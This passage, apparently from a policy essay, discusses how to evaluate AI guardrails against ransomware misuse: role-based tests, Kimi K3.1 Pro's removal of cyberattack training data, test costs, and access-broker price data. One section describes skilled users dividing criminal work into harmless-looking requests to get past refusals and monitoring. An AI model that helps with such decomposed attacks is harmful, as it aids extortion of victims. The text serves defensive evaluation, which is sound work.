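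Developers could measure the effect of guardrails by running each role's test twice, once with guardrails and once without. The difference would show how many attacks the guardrails prevent, or how much extra work they create for the attacker. A refusal rate alone shows neither, because a user who is refused may ask again.

### Dividing the work into harmless requests

Skilled users can divide a criminal project into requests that look harmless. Programmers on the forums already worked in small, generic steps, even though they mostly had nothing to hide. An experienced criminal programmer would probably work the same way, and a model has little reason to refuse a request to fix a database connection.

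This is a strong objection to relying on refusals, and it applies most to the people who may cause the most harm. Novices often do not know the steps, so they are more likely to ask for help with the whole crime at once.

However, an agent is useful to an affiliate largely because it can take a broad goal and work out the steps itself. An affiliate who has to divide the work into separate requests and plan every step loses some of the time the agent would save, and would find it harder to attack ten networks at once. Guardrails might therefore reduce the number of attacks even if they never prevent a determined person from completing one.

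A test of guardrails should include skilled people who can divide the work as they like. Guardrails that cut the number of attacks these people complete from nine a week to three are useful, even if every participant still gets past them, while a cut from nine to eight achieves little. Developers would also learn whether monitoring an account over several weeks reveals a project that no single request would.

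### Open-weight models and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Monitoring works only when people use a developer's own service, so it does not cover open-weight models. In July, British and American government testers jointly assessed one such model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 32% of a set of tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and that it outperformed the previous leader among open-weight models.

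The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI has estimated open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If that gap holds, guardrails on a closed model would delay criminals' unrestricted use of similar abilities by roughly half a year.

Moonshot tried a safeguard that users cannot simply switch off. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The table shows how many tasks four models solved on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

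| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the new model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3. Much of that improvement probably comes from better general coding ability, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model less useful to everyone.

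The market-price argument applies to models too. An attacker who cannot get the uncut version of Kimi can use DeepSeek's model, so the best available score falls from 90.5% to 85.7%, only half the drop in Kimi's own score. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do, and on this test it succeeded. The cuts would achieve much more if other developers of open models also made them.

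The test also covers only one part of an attack. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises substantial improvements in financial research and the ability to process a million tokens (pieces of text) at once. Constantin reports that the share of false claims on another Moonshot test fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. All three could help an extortionist search stolen financial records, and removing cyberattack material would probably do little to prevent that. A role-based evaluation would have tested data review as well as hacking.

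Open models are also difficult and expensive to run, which limits who uses them. Kimi K3's files take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, which makes the model far too large for an ordinary computer to run. In July 2026, a threat analyst told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required considerable expertise and computing power. Tests should therefore include the cost of setting up and running the model, because a novice may be unable to afford what an established ransomware group easily can.

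### Cost and shelf life

Role-based tests would cost much more than automatically marked hacking tasks. If 150 people took part for eight hours at $50 an hour, their pay alone would be $60,000, and skilled intruders would charge more. The results would also date quickly. RAND finished its trial in January 2026 and published the results in May. By then, newer agents could solve the challenges that nearly all its participants had failed.

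However, once researchers have built a practice network and measured how people perform without AI, they can reuse that work to test each new model. RAND's follow-up did much the same for less than $20 in model fees. *I Do Intend to Deliver* comes with its code, scoring scheme and transcripts, so others can repeat the test on later models.

Developers could run these automated tests on every major model and hold a trial with people only when the results changed substantially. They also do not need to test every role equally often. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. For ransomware, that would probably mean giving intrusion and data review priority over malware writing.

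Tests with skilled affiliates would remain expensive, because researchers need to see how much supervision the agents require. The tests would need fewer participants if each one worked both with and without AI, on different networks and in random order. Comparing each person's results under the two conditions would make differences in skill matter less. Even so, a trial with 20 penetration testers could detect only a large effect.

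The comparison figures also need updating, because a test that still used the 2023 price of access would exaggerate what agents add. But checking a price takes much less work than repeating a trial.

### Checking the results against the market

If agents can break into networks as cheaply as a test suggests, the price of access should fall, or brokers should lose customers. But prices are a noisy signal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports that 39% of sales in late 2024 were priced at $500–1,000, although the average was just over $2,700. SANS, a security training organisation, gives an average offer of about $671 for 2025.

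| Period | Average price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $1,400 | The Record |
| Late 2024, three forums | Just over $2,700 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 2025 | About $671 | SANS |
| Late 2025, five forums | $113,275 | Rapid7 |
| Late 2025, RAMP only | Almost $6,400 | Rapid7 |
| 2026 | $439 | The Record |

Prices in the table rise enormously and then collapse. They rise mainly because Rapid7 had added DarkForums, a forum with very high asking prices. If every thread stated a price and the other forums averaged as much as RAMP, the average on DarkForums would be about $260,000. Individual sellers can also distort the figures, since two users posted 79% of the RAMP threads that Rapid7 analysed. A useful price index would track the median for one kind of access on one forum, and use completed sales where possible.

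Even a reliable fall in the price of access would not show that AI caused it. Chainalysis links the growing supply of access to both AI and stolen login data, and more infostealer infections could lower prices even if agents had no effect. Researchers also need to look at spending. Chainalysis found that payments to brokers were about the same as in previous years. If the average price halved while spending stayed level, attackers must have bought about twice as many accesses, which would not fit the idea of agents replacing brokers.

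The time between buying access and collecting a ransom could show whether agents speed up the work in between. Chainalysis reports that jumps in payments to access brokers typically come about 30 days before increases in ransom payments and in victims named on leak sites. If agents make intrusion and data review much faster, this gap should shrink. Slow negotiations could hide part of the change, so the date a group first names a victim might be a better endpoint than the ransom payment.

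Blockchain figures need time to be revised before anyone uses them this way. Chainalysis first estimated 2024 ransom payments at $813 million and later raised the estimate to $892 million, according to BeInCrypto. An increase of about 10% caused by late information could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI.

To test guardrails, Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what people charge for content that mainstream models refuse to produce. Their example is a seller who in 2023 charged $1 for each fake nude image of a real person. If untrained users could make such images with an ordinary chatbot, few people would pay for them. The same method could work for cybercrime, using the price of unrestricted access to a leading model. A rising price might mean that guardrails had improved or that more people wanted access, so researchers would also need to estimate the number of sales.

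Aguirre and colleagues propose a more direct check, a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity. An AI developer can see what a banned user asked for, and an incident investigator can see what happened on the victim's network, but neither usually sees both. The two could match dates and targets to find out how many projects begun with AI ended in a real attack, and at which step the others failed.
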